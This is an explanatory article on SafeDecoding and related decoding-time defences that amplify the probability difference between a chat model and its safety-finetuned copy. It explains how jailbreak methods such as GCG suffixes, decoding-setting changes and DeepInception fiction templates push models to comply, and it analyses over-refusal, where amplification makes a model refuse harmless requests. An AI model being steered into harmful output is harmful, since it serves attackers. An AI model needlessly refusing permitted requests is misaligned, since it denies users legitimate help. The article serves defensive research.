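# Raising refusal rates by contrasting a language model with its safety-finetuned version

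## Next-token probabilities, refusals and safety finetuning

Contrasting a language model with its safety-finetuned version can make the model refuse harmful requests more often. The safety-finetuned version is a copy of the original model with further training on refusals. Given the same request, the copy usually assigns higher probabilities than the original to next words that open a refusal, such as "Sorry" or "I cannot". As the original model writes, the method subtracts its probabilities from the copy's, multiplies the difference by some factor, and adds the result to the original's probabilities. *SafeDecoding* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) proposed this as a defence against jailbreak prompts, which are requests worded to make a safety-trained model answer what it would normally refuse.

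### From scores to words

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("breaking" may be one token, or two, "break" and "ing"). At each step, the model processes the user's request and any response so far, then computes a number called a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit can be any real number. The softmax function turns the logits into next-token probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the total, so that every probability is positive and they add up to 1. For example, if the vocabulary had only three tokens, "Sure", "I" and "Sorry", with logits 5, 3 and 2, their probabilities would be 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%.

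A decoding method then picks a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, here "Sure". Sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so about one response in 24 would open with "Sorry". Common variants sample only from the *k* most probable tokens (top-k) or from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least *p* (top-p). Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that changing the decoding settings was enough to jailbreak many open-source models. *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a benchmark of refusals, cites that finding as a caution about its own fixed settings.

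The chosen token is added to the text, and the model computes the next set of probabilities from the longer text. Ordinary decoding never deletes a token. After "Sure, here is" the likely continuation is an answer, and after "Sorry, I cannot" it is a reason for not answering, so an early choice shifts the probabilities of everything after it. Attackers exploit this with methods such as GCG, which Zou and colleagues published in 2023. GCG searches for a string of odd characters that, when pasted after a harmful request, makes an affirmative opening as probable as possible. Zou and colleagues found that forcing such an opening was generally enough to get the rest of the answer.

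Xu and colleagues gave Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, a harmful request with a GCG string attached, and ranked the candidates for the first token of the response by probability. "Sure" was by far the most likely, but "I", "Sorry" and "As" (as in "As an AI") were still on the list, and the model would refuse the request if the sampler picked one of them.

The method relies on the empirical finding that, under attack, refusal-opening tokens such as "Sorry" stay near the top of a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Softmax guarantees only that their probability stays above zero, as it does for every token. A response that starts with a refusal-opening token can still comply. "I" also begins "I can help with that", and in 31 of 250 responses Xu and colleagues saw a model reject a harmful request and then go along with it.

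### Safety finetuning and the probability difference

A pretrained base model has learned only to predict text. Developers turn it into a chat model by finetuning it, which means training it further on a smaller and more selective set of examples. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) describes the usual aim as a helpful and harmless model, which answers innocuous requests and refuses harmful ones. In its simplest form, safety finetuning uses examples that pair a harmful request with a refusal. Training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make each token of the refusal more probable given the tokens before it. Most refusals open with one of a handful of words, so training raises the probability of those words repeatedly.

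Adjusting all of a model's weights takes a lot of computation. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps them fixed and instead trains pairs of thin matrices, adding the product of each pair to one of the model's large weight matrices. Xu and colleagues used a rank of 16, which means the thin matrices are 16 numbers wide. At that rank, the pair for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 131,000 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in the matrix itself. Xu and colleagues report that finetuning any of their models this way took less than a minute. LoRA also doesn't change the vocabulary, so the original and finetuned models score the same tokens, and one model's probabilities can be subtracted from the other's.

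The probability difference, or delta, is the safety-finetuned model's probability for a token minus the original model's, at the same point in the same text.

$$\Delta(x) = p_{\text{safe}}(x \mid \text{text so far}) - p_{\text{orig}}(x \mid \text{text so far})$$

Suppose that finetuning moves the three-token example as follows.

| First token | Original model | Safety-finetuned model | Difference |
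|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 84.4% | 10.0% | −74.4 points |
| "I" | 11.4% | 50.0% | +38.6 points |
| "Sorry" | 4.2% | 40.0% | +35.8 points |

The differences sum to zero, as they must when both columns sum to 100%. Whatever "I" and "Sorry" gain, "Sure" loses.

Some studies divide where others subtract. The log-probability ratio is the logarithm of one model's probability for a token divided by the other's, and it registers a change from 0.01% to 1% as a large one, which the plain difference hardly does. Averaging this ratio over the whole vocabulary, with the first model's own probabilities as weights, gives the KL divergence, a single number for how far one distribution departs from another:

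$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It also depends on the order of the models, so a figure means little without knowing which came first. In the example, the divergence of the safety-finetuned model from the original is 1.43 (with natural logarithms), and in the other direction it is 1.54. KL divergence also doesn't identify which tokens are responsible. A model that has switched from "Sure" to "Certainly" can have as large a divergence as one that has switched from "Sure" to "Sorry".

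### Two different pairs of models

The literature contains two comparisons that are easy to run together, because both set a "safer" model against a "less safe" one.

The decoding methods compare a chat model with a copy that has had a small amount of extra training on refusals. Several papers call this copy the expert model. The original model has normally had instruction training already, and often a good deal of safety training too. Llama2-7b-chat, one of the five models Xu and colleagues worked with, refuses nearly every plainly worded harmful request without any added defense. Xu and colleagues trained the copy on the original model's own refusals to keep the two models similar, because finetuning on public datasets tends to shift the probabilities of the first few tokens so much that the two models' lists of likely tokens no longer match.

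Most studies of how deep alignment goes compare a pretrained base model with its aligned chat version. The claim of shallow safety alignment, that safety training changes a model's predictions mainly at the first few tokens of a response, is based on this comparison. But the two models differ in much more than refusals. They also differ in whether they answer a question at all (a base model may well continue it with more questions), and in politeness, formatting and preferred length.

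Results from comparing a base model with its chat version are at best suggestive about how a chat model differs from a copy further finetuned for safety. If the base model and its chat version differ mostly at the opening of a response, part of that difference may come from the chat version learning to open like an assistant. A chat model and its safety-finetuned copy both already open responses like an assistant, so the difference between them should be closer to refusal alone, but this has to be measured on that pair.

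### Counting refusals

Attack success rate is the share of harmful or jailbreak prompts that a model answers rather than refuses. It is the standard measure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers that probe language models for harmful output and found it in 66. The rate depends on what researchers count as an answer, and 23 of the 76 papers did not define harm.

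Of the ways to detect a refusal, phrase matching takes the least compute. A program searches each response for strings on a fixed list, and scores the response as a refusal if it finds any of them and as a successful attack if it finds none. Xu and colleagues start from a list by Zou and colleagues, as do Wan and colleagues. The version that Wan and colleagues print has 37 entries, among them "I cannot" and "My apologies", but also "never", "is not" and "Hello!". Xu and colleagues removed "Hello", since it doesn't indicate a refusal, and added strings for particular models.

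With a list like this, a response that gives full instructions but warns the user never to follow them counts as a refusal, and one that wanders off the subject counts as a successful attack. Xu and colleagues report a clear case of the second error. They defended Llama2 by splitting the prompt's words into smaller tokens, then attacked it with DeepInception, a template that wraps the request in fiction. Phrase matching put the attack success rate at 40%, but GPT-4 gave the responses an average harm rating of 1.16 on a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5.

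How closely phrase matching agrees with human labels depends on the responses being judged. *SORRY-Bench* measured evaluators' agreement with human labels using Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Phrase matching scored 0.37, GPT-4o 0.79, and a finetuned judge with only 7 billion parameters 0.81. Wan and colleagues found a higher kappa for phrase matching, 0.69, on 1,040 responses to GCG attacks. Their one human annotator counted 48 of the attacks as successes. Phrase matching missed 7 of these and wrongly counted 27 failed attacks as successes, while their best judge model missed 9 and wrongly counted 8. The gap between the two studies probably comes from the responses they used. All eight evaluators in Wan and colleagues' study agreed that 918 of the 1,040 attacks had failed, so most of the responses were easy to judge. *SORRY-Bench* includes translated and encoded requests,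 which often draw responses that neither refuse nor help.

Phrase matching has a further problem with methods that work by raising the probability of "Sorry", because it looks for the same strings that these methods promote. A response that apologises and then gives the harmful instructions counts as a successful defence under phrase matching. *SORRY-Bench* would score it as fulfilling the request, because its criterion is whether the content helps, regardless of the opening. A low attack success rate measured by phrase matching therefore needs to be accompanied by a harm rating, which both Xu and colleagues and Arditi and colleagues provide.

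Such ratings usually come from judge models, which are language models prompted or finetuned to classify responses. Apologies can bias these models too. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) tested 11 judge models by asking which was safer, a response or the same response with an apology added at the start. The right answer is always a tie. GPT-4 Turbo preferred the apologetic version almost every time, and most of the others leaned the same way, though one leaned clearly against it. The effect shrank to 15 points at most when the two responses came from different models, and the judges date from 2023 and 2024. Still, this bias would inflate the safety ratings of the kind of defence discussed here, which raises refusal rates.

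Other checks have found the opposite error. Human reviewers of 500 verdicts in *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that take audio input, found 43 safe responses that the judge had marked unsafe and only 3 unsafe ones that it had marked safe. All 43 opened with a clear refusal and then discussed the topic harmlessly, for example by explaining why the request was dangerous. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that four common safety judges did little better than chance against human labels on jailbreak outputs. People labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which leaves out the easy refusals, so the result makes the judges look worse than they are. It still suggests that judges are weakest on contested cases. Some judges also refuse to give a verdict, as Llama-3-8b often did in *SORRY-Bench* in reaction to the unsafe request it was shown.

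Researchers also have to choose which outcome to count, and a better judge would not settle that choice. "Did not refuse" and "complied" are different outcomes, because a response can also be evasive or garbled. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) had eight judge models sort the same 900 responses into refusals, evasions, compliance and gibberish. Depending on the judge, the share of non-refusals ranged from 38.4% to 61.4%, and the share of compliance from 1.0% to 24.8%. Most of the spread in compliance came from three small judges that classified compliant answers as evasions. An attack success rate could be either of these shares, so rates from papers with different judges are hardly comparable. Comparisons within one paper, under one judge, are more reliable, as long as the defence does not change the style of the responses in a way that affects the judge's classifications.

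Attack success rate doesn't measure how a model handles harmless requests, so a model that refused everything would score a perfect 0%. Needless refusal, which much of the literature calls over-refusal, is the refusal of a request that the model could safely have answered. It is a risk here because Xu and colleagues found that their safety-finetuned model, used alone, tended to refuse harmless prompts as well. Phrase matching measures needless refusal poorly. The list of refusal phrases includes "never" and "is not", so a good answer about houseplants counts as a refusal if it advises the reader never to water a cactus in winter.

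## Theory: what adding the difference does to the probabilities

The most direct way to add the difference back is to work on the probabilities themselves, as Xu and colleagues do. With *p* for the original model's probability and *p′* for the safety-finetuned model's, a token's new value is

$$p_{\text{new}} = p + \alpha\,(p' - p)$$

The amplification factor α sets how much of the difference the rule adds. At α = 0 the rule gives the original model's probabilities, and at α = 1 it gives the safety-finetuned model's. Between 0 and 1 it gives a weighted average of the two, and sampling from that average is equivalent to tossing a weighted coin before each token to decide which model picks it. Above 1 the rule extrapolates, moving the probabilities beyond the safety-finetuned model's in the direction that finetuning changed them.

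The differences sum to zero, so the new values still sum to 1, but extrapolation can push some of them below 0 or above 1. A program then has to set the negative values to zero and renormalise the rest by dividing them by their total. Xu and colleagues have to renormalise even when no value is negative, because they apply the rule only to tokens that rank near the top for both models.

### A harmful request

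Suppose a jailbreak prompt has made "Sure" by far the most likely first token, only five tokens are possible, and α is 3.

| First token | Original model | Safety-finetuned model | 3 × difference | New value | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 80% | 30% | −150 points | −70% | 0% |
| "I" | 8% | 40% | +96 points | 104% | 61.2% |
| "Sorry" | 5% | 20% | +45 points | 50% | 29.4% |
| "Here" | 4% | 4% | 0 points | 4% | 2.4% |
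| "As" | 3% | 6% | +9 points | 12% | 7.1% |

The three refusal-opening tokens, "I", "Sorry" and "As", have 16% of the probability in the original model, 66% in the safety-finetuned one and about 98% after amplification. "Sure" drops from 30% in the safety-finetuned model to zero after amplification.

A token drops out like this when its new value is negative. Setting *p* + α(*p′* − *p*) below zero and solving for *p′* gives the condition

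$$p' < p\left(1 - \frac{1}{\alpha}\right)$$

With α = 3, a token drops out if finetuning has cut its probability to less than two thirds of its original value. The threshold is a half with α = 2 and nine tenths with α = 10, so at very high settings almost any token that lost probability drops out. At α = 1 or below, no token can drop out.

In the example, the probability of "Sure" reaches zero at α = 1.6, when the refusal-opening tokens already have 96% of the probability. Raising α from 1.6 to 3 adds less than two percentage points to their share.

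The new value also can't be more than α times *p′*, so a word that is rare in the safety-finetuned model stays rare, even if finetuning made it a thousand times more probable.

### The same difference on a logarithmic scale

The other way is to add the difference between the logarithms of the probabilities:

$$\log p_{\text{new}} = \log p + \alpha\,(\log p' - \log p) - \log Z$$

Here *Z* is whatever number makes the new probabilities sum to 1. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

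$$p_{\text{new}} \propto p^{\,1-\alpha}\,(p')^{\alpha}$$

At α = 3 this is *p′* cubed divided by *p* squared. On the same five tokens it gives the following.

| First token | *p′* / *p* | *p′*³ / *p*² | Renormalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.375 | 0.042 | 0.3% |
| "I" | 5 | 10 | 74.0% |
| "Sorry" | 4 | 3.2 | 23.7% |
| "Here" | 1 | 0.04 | 0.3% |
| "As" | 2 | 0.24 | 1.8% |

The tokens that open a refusal get about 99% of the probability, almost the same as under the first rule. "Sure" keeps a probability of 0.3%, because a product of positive numbers is never zero. "Here" becomes less likely than before, even though finetuning didn't change its probability, because the weights of "I" and "Sorry" have grown so much.

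The log rule is easiest to follow through the odds between two tokens. For any tokens *u* and *v*, *Z* cancels:

$$\log\frac{p_{\text{new}}(u)}{p_{\text{new}}(v)} = \log\frac{p(u)}{p(v)} + \alpha\left[\log\frac{p'(u)}{p(u)} - \log\frac{p'(v)}{p(v)}\right]$$

The log-odds therefore change linearly with α. In the example, each unit of α multiplies the odds of "I" against "Sure" by 13.3 (5 divided by 0.375). The odds are 1 to 10 at α = 0, 4 to 3 at α = 1 (the safety-finetuned model), and 237 to 1 at α = 3. A negative α divides the odds by the same factor per unit, which lowers refusal rates.

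Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, use this straight line to estimate how often a model still makes a mistake that finetuning has made rare, such as writing insecure code. They reverse the sign convention used here, so the original model is still at 0 but the finetuned model is at −1. They point out that the meaning of α depends on the particular finetuned copy. If longer training doubled every log-probability ratio, an α of 1.5 would do what an α of 3 did before. They propose the KL divergence from the original model as a common scale. On that scale, the failure rates of six finetuned versions of one model roughly lined up over four orders of magnitude.

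Reichherzer and colleagues also warn that a linear effect on tokens does not imply a linear effect on whole responses. In their measurements, the logarithm of the failure rate changed roughly linearly with α over part of the range and then curved. An experimenter who doubles α therefore can't reliably predict the change in the attack success rate, even though the change in the log-odds of "Sorry" is known exactly.

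### Where the log rule came from

The log rule is older than *SafeDecoding*, and subtracting plain probabilities is the exception in this literature. *DExperts* (Liu, Sap and colleagues, 2021) used three models to make text less toxic. It added α times the difference between the logits of an expert, finetuned on non-toxic comments, and those of an anti-expert, finetuned on toxic ones, to the logits of a base model. If the base model also serves as the anti-expert, this formula reduces to the log rule above.

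With α = 2, the chance that at least one of 25 continuations from GPT-2 Large was toxic fell from 52% to about 13%. The text became somewhat less fluent, as its perplexity, which measures how improbable the text is under a larger model, rose from 25 to 32. A version that used the base model as the expert did worse on both measures, with a 19% chance of at least one toxic continuation and a perplexity of 52. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a less effective contrast between the two models.

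In *Contrastive Decoding*, Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) compared a large model with a small one from the same family to avoid the repetition and drift that small models are prone to. They found that scoring each candidate token only by the difference in log-probability can reward nonsense. In a passage about Barack Obama's birth, the highest-scoring token was "NetMessage". The large model gave it a probability of only 3 in a billion, but that was about 37,000 times the small model's probability.

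The log rule has the same weakness. If a token with those two probabilities appeared in the example above, its weight at α = 3 would be about 4.2, or 24% of the total. Under the probability rule, its new value would be 9 in a billion. This is an extreme case, since a copy with a little extra training stays much closer to its original than a 13-billion-parameter model is to one with 125 million. Still, cubing the ratio magnifies errors in the tail of the distribution, where models are least reliable.

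Most methods guard against this by restricting the candidate tokens. Li and colleagues keep only tokens with at least a tenth of the large model's top probability. *DExperts* keeps only tokens that the base model could have sampled, so amplification can't bring back a token that starts a refusal if the base model couldn't have sampled it.

Two later methods moved the difference from one model to another. In *An Emulator for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models using Small Language Models*, Mitchell, Rafailov and colleagues (2023) took the difference between a small chat model and its pretrained base model, which they called the "behavior delta", and added it to a large pretrained base model to imitate finetuning the large one. They also tried a filter that ignored the delta for improbable tokens, but it had little effect. Factual errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.35 per prompt depending on the filter's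 strictness, compared with 0.30 without a filter.

Liu, Han and colleagues (2024) applied the same formula to Llama 2 in *Tuning Language Models by Proxy*. Adding the difference between the 7-billion-parameter chat and base models to the 70-billion-parameter base model closed 88% of the gap to the real 70-billion-parameter chat model, averaged over tests of knowledge, reasoning and safety. They kept α at 1 in their main experiments but varied it from 0.2 to 2 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. The share of true answers kept rising with α, but the share of informative answers peaked at 0.4. They suggest this is perhaps because too much tuning makes a model more inclined to decline to answer.

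### A harmless request

Xu and colleagues argue that amplification should not affect responses to harmless requests, because both models are likely to answer them and there is little difference to amplify. But that difference may no longer be small once it is multiplied by 3.

Take a harmless request to which the original model opens with "Here" 60% of the time and with "I" 2% of the time. Suppose that finetuning on refusals has moved these to 50% and 12%, and has left the other 38%, spread over many tokens, as it was. The safety-finetuned model still opens with "Here" four times as often as with "I". At α = 3 the probability rule gives

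$$\text{"Here"}: 0.60 + 3(0.50 - 0.60) = 0.30 \qquad \text{"I"}: 0.02 + 3(0.12 - 0.02) = 0.32$$

"I" is now the most probable opening, so greedy decoding will pick it. A refusal need not follow, but if finetuning has also made "cannot" a little more likely after "I", applying the rule again at the next token will amplify that too. A drift that hardly affects the safety-finetuned model's own answers can therefore cause needless refusals.

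As long as no token drops out, the probability rule moves exactly α times as much probability as finetuning did, here 30 points instead of 10. The log rule has no such limit, because it boosts "I" according to its sixfold rise, regardless of how rare "I" was to begin with. On the same numbers it gives "I" 86% and "Here" 7%. The two rules gave nearly the same result on the harmful request, but on this one the log rule does much more damage.

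Under the probability rule with greedy decoding, "I" overtakes "Sure" on the harmful request at α = 0.88 and overtakes "Here" on the harmless one at α = 2.9. Any α between these values gives the desired opening on both requests. Under the log rule, the corresponding range is 0.89 to 1.72. These numbers are invented, and the crossing points would vary between real prompts, probably with some overlap between harmful and harmless ones. But they show why a larger α is not simply safer. Once "Sure" has vanished from the harmful request, raising α has almost no further benefit there, but it keeps moving the harmless request towards refusal.

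Hu, Huang and colleagues (2025) report what looks like a dramatic case in *CARE*. They contrasted Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an "uncensored" version of the same model. As they raised α from 0 to 1, the share of harmful responses fell from 12.28% to 6.55%, but the quality score on responses that needed no intervention fell from 64.5 to almost zero.

Their formula differs from the log rule, and the difference may account for much of the collapse. They subtract α times the second model's logits from the first model's without adding anything back. At α = 1, only the difference between the two models' logits is left for each token, regardless of how plausible the token is. If the two models agreed perfectly, every token would be equally probable and the output would be noise, whereas the log rule would leave the output unchanged. The models agree most on harmless requests. The result is therefore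 a better argument against that formula than against amplification in general.

### The difference as a reward

The log rule has a justification that the probability rule lacks. Developers often train a model by reinforcement learning, in which a score called a reward measures how good each response is. To stop the model from chasing the reward into gibberish, they subtract a penalty for departing from the model they started with. Training then maximises

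$$\text{average reward} - \beta \times D_{\text{KL}}(p' \,\|\, p)$$

where β is the weight of the penalty. This problem has a known exact solution. For a response *y* with reward *r*(*y*), the best possible model has

$$p'(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}}{Z} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \log\frac{p'(y)}{p(y)} = \frac{r(y)}{\beta} - \log Z$$

*Z* is the same for all responses to a given prompt, so the log-probability ratio equals the reward divided by the penalty weight, plus a constant that doesn't affect how the responses rank.

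Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*, worked out what this implies for scaling the ratio. Putting the solution into the log rule gives

$$p(y)^{1-\alpha}\,p'(y)^{\alpha} \propto p(y)\,e^{\,\alpha r(y)/\beta}$$

which is the solution to the same training problem with a penalty of β/α. So α = 3 yields the model that training would have produced with a third of the penalty. For whole responses the result is exact, but computing it would mean adding up over every possible response to find the new *Z*. Liu and colleagues therefore apply the rule one token at a time, and that is only an approximation.

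The approximation goes wrong because a token's correct weight depends on what can come after it. In the harmful example, suppose the original model follows "I" with "can" 90% of the time and "cannot" 10%, while the safety-finetuned model does so 20% and 80% of the time. Suppose also that the two models continue identically after "Sorry". Amplifying whole responses at α = 3 multiplies the weight of "I" by about 51, nearly all of it from "I cannot". The token-by-token rule omits this factor when it chooses the first token, because it renormalises each step without accounting for later ones. It makes "I" about 3 times as likely as "Sorry", while the exact rule makes it 160 times as likely. The error is harmless here because both openings lead to refusals. It would matter more if finetuning had also taught the model to refuse after "Sure".

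*From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) gives the general relation for a model trained to the optimum, in which β times a token's log-probability ratio equals the token's own reward plus the change it makes in value. Value here is the reward expected from the rest of the response, taking the penalty into account, and it depends on β. Multiplying the ratio by 3 therefore triples values that belong to the old penalty, whereas training with a third of the penalty would produce different values. In the *TokenRatio* (2026) formula, the normalising constant likewise depends on both the text so far and β. The whole-response version has no such error because the intermediate values cancel over a complete response, as *TreeBoN* (2024) sets out.

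Liu and colleagues tested how much the error matters in practice by comparing token-by-token amplification with models retrained at the lower penalty. A judge model compared responses to 1,000 summarisation queries, and the two approaches generally agreed, even with α as high as 10. That is good evidence for the approximation in summarisation, but for safety they offer only illustrations with a small chat model, Zephyr-7b. Asked how to make a fake credit card, it gave instructions at α = 0 and a clear warning at α = 1. At α = 10 it still warned the user, but it ran words together and began to lose coherence.

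Amplifying token by token also roughly doubles decoding time and memory, because both models have to run. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) proposes to avoid this by training a single model to match the combined probabilities.

Xu and colleagues trained their safety-finetuned model on examples of refusals, not on a reward. Mitchell and colleagues note that the mathematics still applies, because any finetuned model is the optimal solution for some reward, namely the one defined by its own log-probability ratio. The reward interpretation therefore fits every finetuned model, so it tells us nothing about any particular one. If finetuning shifted a model from "Here" to "I" on requests for recipes, the implied reward is higher for "I" on those requests, and α = 3 triples that reward.

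### Harm or a habit of refusing

Neither rule contains a term for harm. Each multiplies whatever finetuning changed, so the algebra is the same whether finetuning taught the model to recognise harmful requests better or only to say "Sorry" more often. We can't tell these apart from the outputs either, because even a mere habit of refusing doesn't affect all requests alike.

Suppose finetuning only instilled a habit of refusing, and multiplied the odds of a refusing opening by 13.3 on every request, harmful or not. The original model already distinguishes the two kinds of request to some degree. Say its odds of refusing are 1 to 10 on a harmful request under a jailbreak and 1 to 1,000 on a harmless one. The log rule then gives the following odds.

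| α | Harmful request | Harmless request |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 10 | 1 to 1,000 |
| 1 | 1.3 to 1 | 1 to 75 |
| 2 | 18 to 1 | 1 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 237 to 1 | 2.4 to 1 |

At α = 1 this model refuses most harmful requests and hardly any harmless ones, but its ability to tell them apart comes entirely from the original model, not from finetuning. The difference between the two models carries no information about harm, and by α = 3 the model is more likely than not to refuse the harmless request.

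A low rate of needless refusal at one setting of α is therefore weak evidence that the difference encodes harm. A better test would be to measure the difference on harmful and harmless requests with similar wording and check whether it is larger on the harmful ones. There is some reason to expect that the difference at least partly encodes a habit of refusing regardless of the request, because Xu and colleagues' finetuning data consists entirely of harmful requests followed by refusals, and a model could fit such data perfectly by refusing everything.

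## The first controlled test: SafeDecoding

*SafeDecoding*'s finetuning set contains at most 72 such examples. Xu and colleagues collected 36 harmful requests in 18 categories, such as hate speech, weapons and animal abuse, drawing on 2022 work by Ganguli and colleagues on probing language models for harmful output. (A later poster by Xu and colleagues gives 32 requests in 16 categories, probably an earlier count.) They avoided wording close to that of AdvBench, the set of harmful requests they used for testing, so that the copy could not do well just by having seen the test questions.

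The original model answered each request twice, with sampling settings that encourage variety. GPT-4 then checked whether each answer explicitly rejected the request, and only those that did went into the set. This is easy with a model that already refuses plainly worded harmful requests, but it was harder with Dolphin, an "uncensored" model that seldom refuses anything. To get refusals from it, Xu and colleagues changed its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before the user's request) to describe a model that wants to reject requests and gives its reasons.

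Finetuning went through the set twice, one example at a time, which comes to at most 144 updates of the LoRA matrices.

### Choosing the first two tokens

The program then writes each response as follows.

1. It runs the original and the safety-finetuned model on the same text and ranks the tokens by probability in each.
2. It takes the top *k* tokens from both lists, and raises *k* until the two lists have at least *c* tokens in common. Only the shared tokens remain as candidates.
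3. It gives each candidate the new value *p* + α(*p′* − *p*), renormalises the values, and picks a token.
4. It repeats this until it has *m* tokens. The original model writes the rest of the response alone.

The defaults are *m* = 2, *c* = 5 and α = 3.

Suppose the two lists for the first token look like this.

| Rank | Original model | Safety-finetuned model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Sure" | "I" |
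| 2 | "Here" | "Sure" |
| 3 | "I" | "Sorry" |
| 4 | "Certainly" | "As" |
| 5 | "Sorry" | "It" |
| 6 | "As" | "Unfortunately" |
| 7 | "To" | "Here" |

The top tokens differ, so at *k* = 1 the lists share nothing. At *k* = 2 they share "Sure", at *k* = 3 also "I", and at *k* = 5 also "Sorry". At *k* = 7 they add "As" and "Here", for a total of five shared tokens. "Unfortunately" is a good way to open a refusal, but it isn't among the original model's top seven tokens, so the program can't choose it however large α is.

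This step is also why Xu and colleagues avoided public refusal data. If finetuning had taught the copy to start its responses in a different style, the two lists would overlap less, and *k* would have to be much larger for them to share five tokens. Some of those five would then be improbable in both models, and the program might pick one that is ungrammatical or meaningless in context.

SafeDecoding stops applying the rule after *m* tokens because using it for the whole response could make the model overly conservative with ordinary users, and running two models throughout is slow. Zou and colleagues had found that an affirmative opening is generally enough to get a harmful answer, which suggested that controlling the opening might be enough to prevent one.

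With α at 3, some of the new values can be negative. Xu and colleagues say only that they normalise the values to sum to 1. Wang, Zhu and Cheng (2025), in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding*, mention softmax as one way to do this. Softmax makes every value positive but flattens the distribution. In the earlier five-token example, softmax would give "Sure" 7% and "I" 40%, compared with 0% and 61% when negative values are set to zero.

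The choice makes no difference under greedy decoding, which Xu and colleagues used by default, because both procedures give the same token the highest probability. It does matter under sampling. When they used top-p sampling instead, attack success rose slightly as *p* increased. They attribute this to sampling harmful tokens whose probability the rule had reduced, so at least some of those tokens must have kept a probability above zero.

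### Results on Vicuna and Llama2

The main tests used six jailbreak attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DeepInception, SAP30 and templates from GPTFuzzer. For GCG, AutoDAN and PAIR, Xu and colleagues generated attack prompts for each model from 50 AdvBench requests. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna-7B, measured by phrase matching, with GPT-4's average harm rating (1 to 5) in brackets. Self-Examination, in which the model checks its own output for harm, is the strongest of the six rival defences on most of these attacks.

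| Attack | No defence | Self-Examination | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% (4.70) | 12% (1.40) | 4% (1.12) |
| AutoDAN | 88% (4.92) | 4% (1.14) | 0% (1.08) |
| PAIR | 88% (4.66) | 12% (1.60) | 4% (1.22) |
| DeepInception | 100% (3.62) | 88% (3.00) | 0% (1.08) |
| SAP30 | 83% (4.18) | 16% (1.44) | 9% (1.34) |
| Templates | 40% (3.63) | 12% (1.44) | 5% (1.44) |

On Vicuna, the harm ratings fall along with the attack success rates, so the improvement is not just an artefact of counting responses that contain apologies. With 50 prompts, each response changes the attack success rate by two percentage points, and 0 successes out of 50 is compatible with a true rate of about 6%. This uncertainty is far too small to explain the gap between the defended and undefended model, but SafeDecoding and Self-Examination differ by only two responses on AutoDAN.

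The defences differed most against DeepInception. None of the other five rivals brought the attack's success rate on Vicuna below 100%. A filter that blocks improbable text stopped GCG completely, because GCG uses strings of odd characters, but it did nothing against the other attacks, which use readable prose.

Llama2-7b-chat left less room for improvement. GCG succeeded 32% of the time without a defence and never with SafeDecoding, while PAIR's success rate fell from 18% to 4%. Simpler defences blocked attacks about as well on this model. ICD, which puts an example of a refusal into the prompt, cut every attack's success rate to 0%. But it also lowered Llama2's score on MT-Bench, a test of following instructions scored out of 10, from 6.38 to 3.96, compared with 6.07 under SafeDecoding. Self-Examination lowered the score to 1.31, which suggests that Llama2 often flagged its own harmless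 answers as harmful.

Self-Reminder adds a sentence or two to the prompt, asking the model to be responsible. On Llama2, it stopped all GCG and AutoDAN attacks but let through 14% of PAIR attacks and 4% of DeepInception attacks. It needs no second model and adds only 1% to the time per token. Xu and colleagues give no helpfulness scores for it, so their results can't establish whether SafeDecoding is the better choice for a model that is already fairly safe.

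On Vicuna, SafeDecoding lowered the MT-Bench score from 6.70 to 6.63. On Just-Eval, which scores responses to 800 varied instructions on five-point scales, helpfulness fell from 4.25 to 4.07 and depth from 3.92 to 3.71, while clarity and factual accuracy rose slightly. Time per token rose by just 7% on Vicuna and 3% on Llama2, because the second model runs for only two tokens of a response.

Both benchmarks consist mostly of ordinary tasks such as writing, reasoning and coding, so they don't measure needless refusal. The two harmless exchanges that Xu and colleagues print are about the largest star in the galaxy and caring for a wooden table. A model could answer all of these and still refuse a harmless request that sounds dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. Other groups later tested the method on requests of this kind.

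### Why the mixture beats the safety-finetuned model

Xu and colleagues also tested the safety-finetuned copy of Vicuna on its own.

| Test | No defence | Safety-finetuned model alone | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 100% | 8% | 4% |
| AutoDAN | 88% | 8% | 0% |
| PAIR | 88% | 18% | 4% |
| DeepInception | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| MT-Bench (out of 10) | 6.70 | 3.46 | 6.63 |
| Just-Eval helpfulness (out of 5) | 4.25 | 2.61 | 4.07 |

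The combination is both safer and more helpful than the copy. At α = 3, the rule extrapolates beyond the copy, so the combination is not a compromise between the two models.

Extrapolation can account for the gain in safety because it can produce a refusal when finetuning has caused a large shift that falls just short of one. Suppose that, after a jailbreak prompt, the original model gives "Sure" a probability of 90% and "I", the start of a refusal, 2%, while the finetuned copy gives them 45% and 30%. The copy alone still opens with "Sure" under greedy decoding. At α = 3, the value of "Sure" becomes 0.90 − 3 × 0.45 = −0.45 and that of "I" becomes 0.02 + 3 × 0.28 = 0.86, so the response opens with "I" instead.

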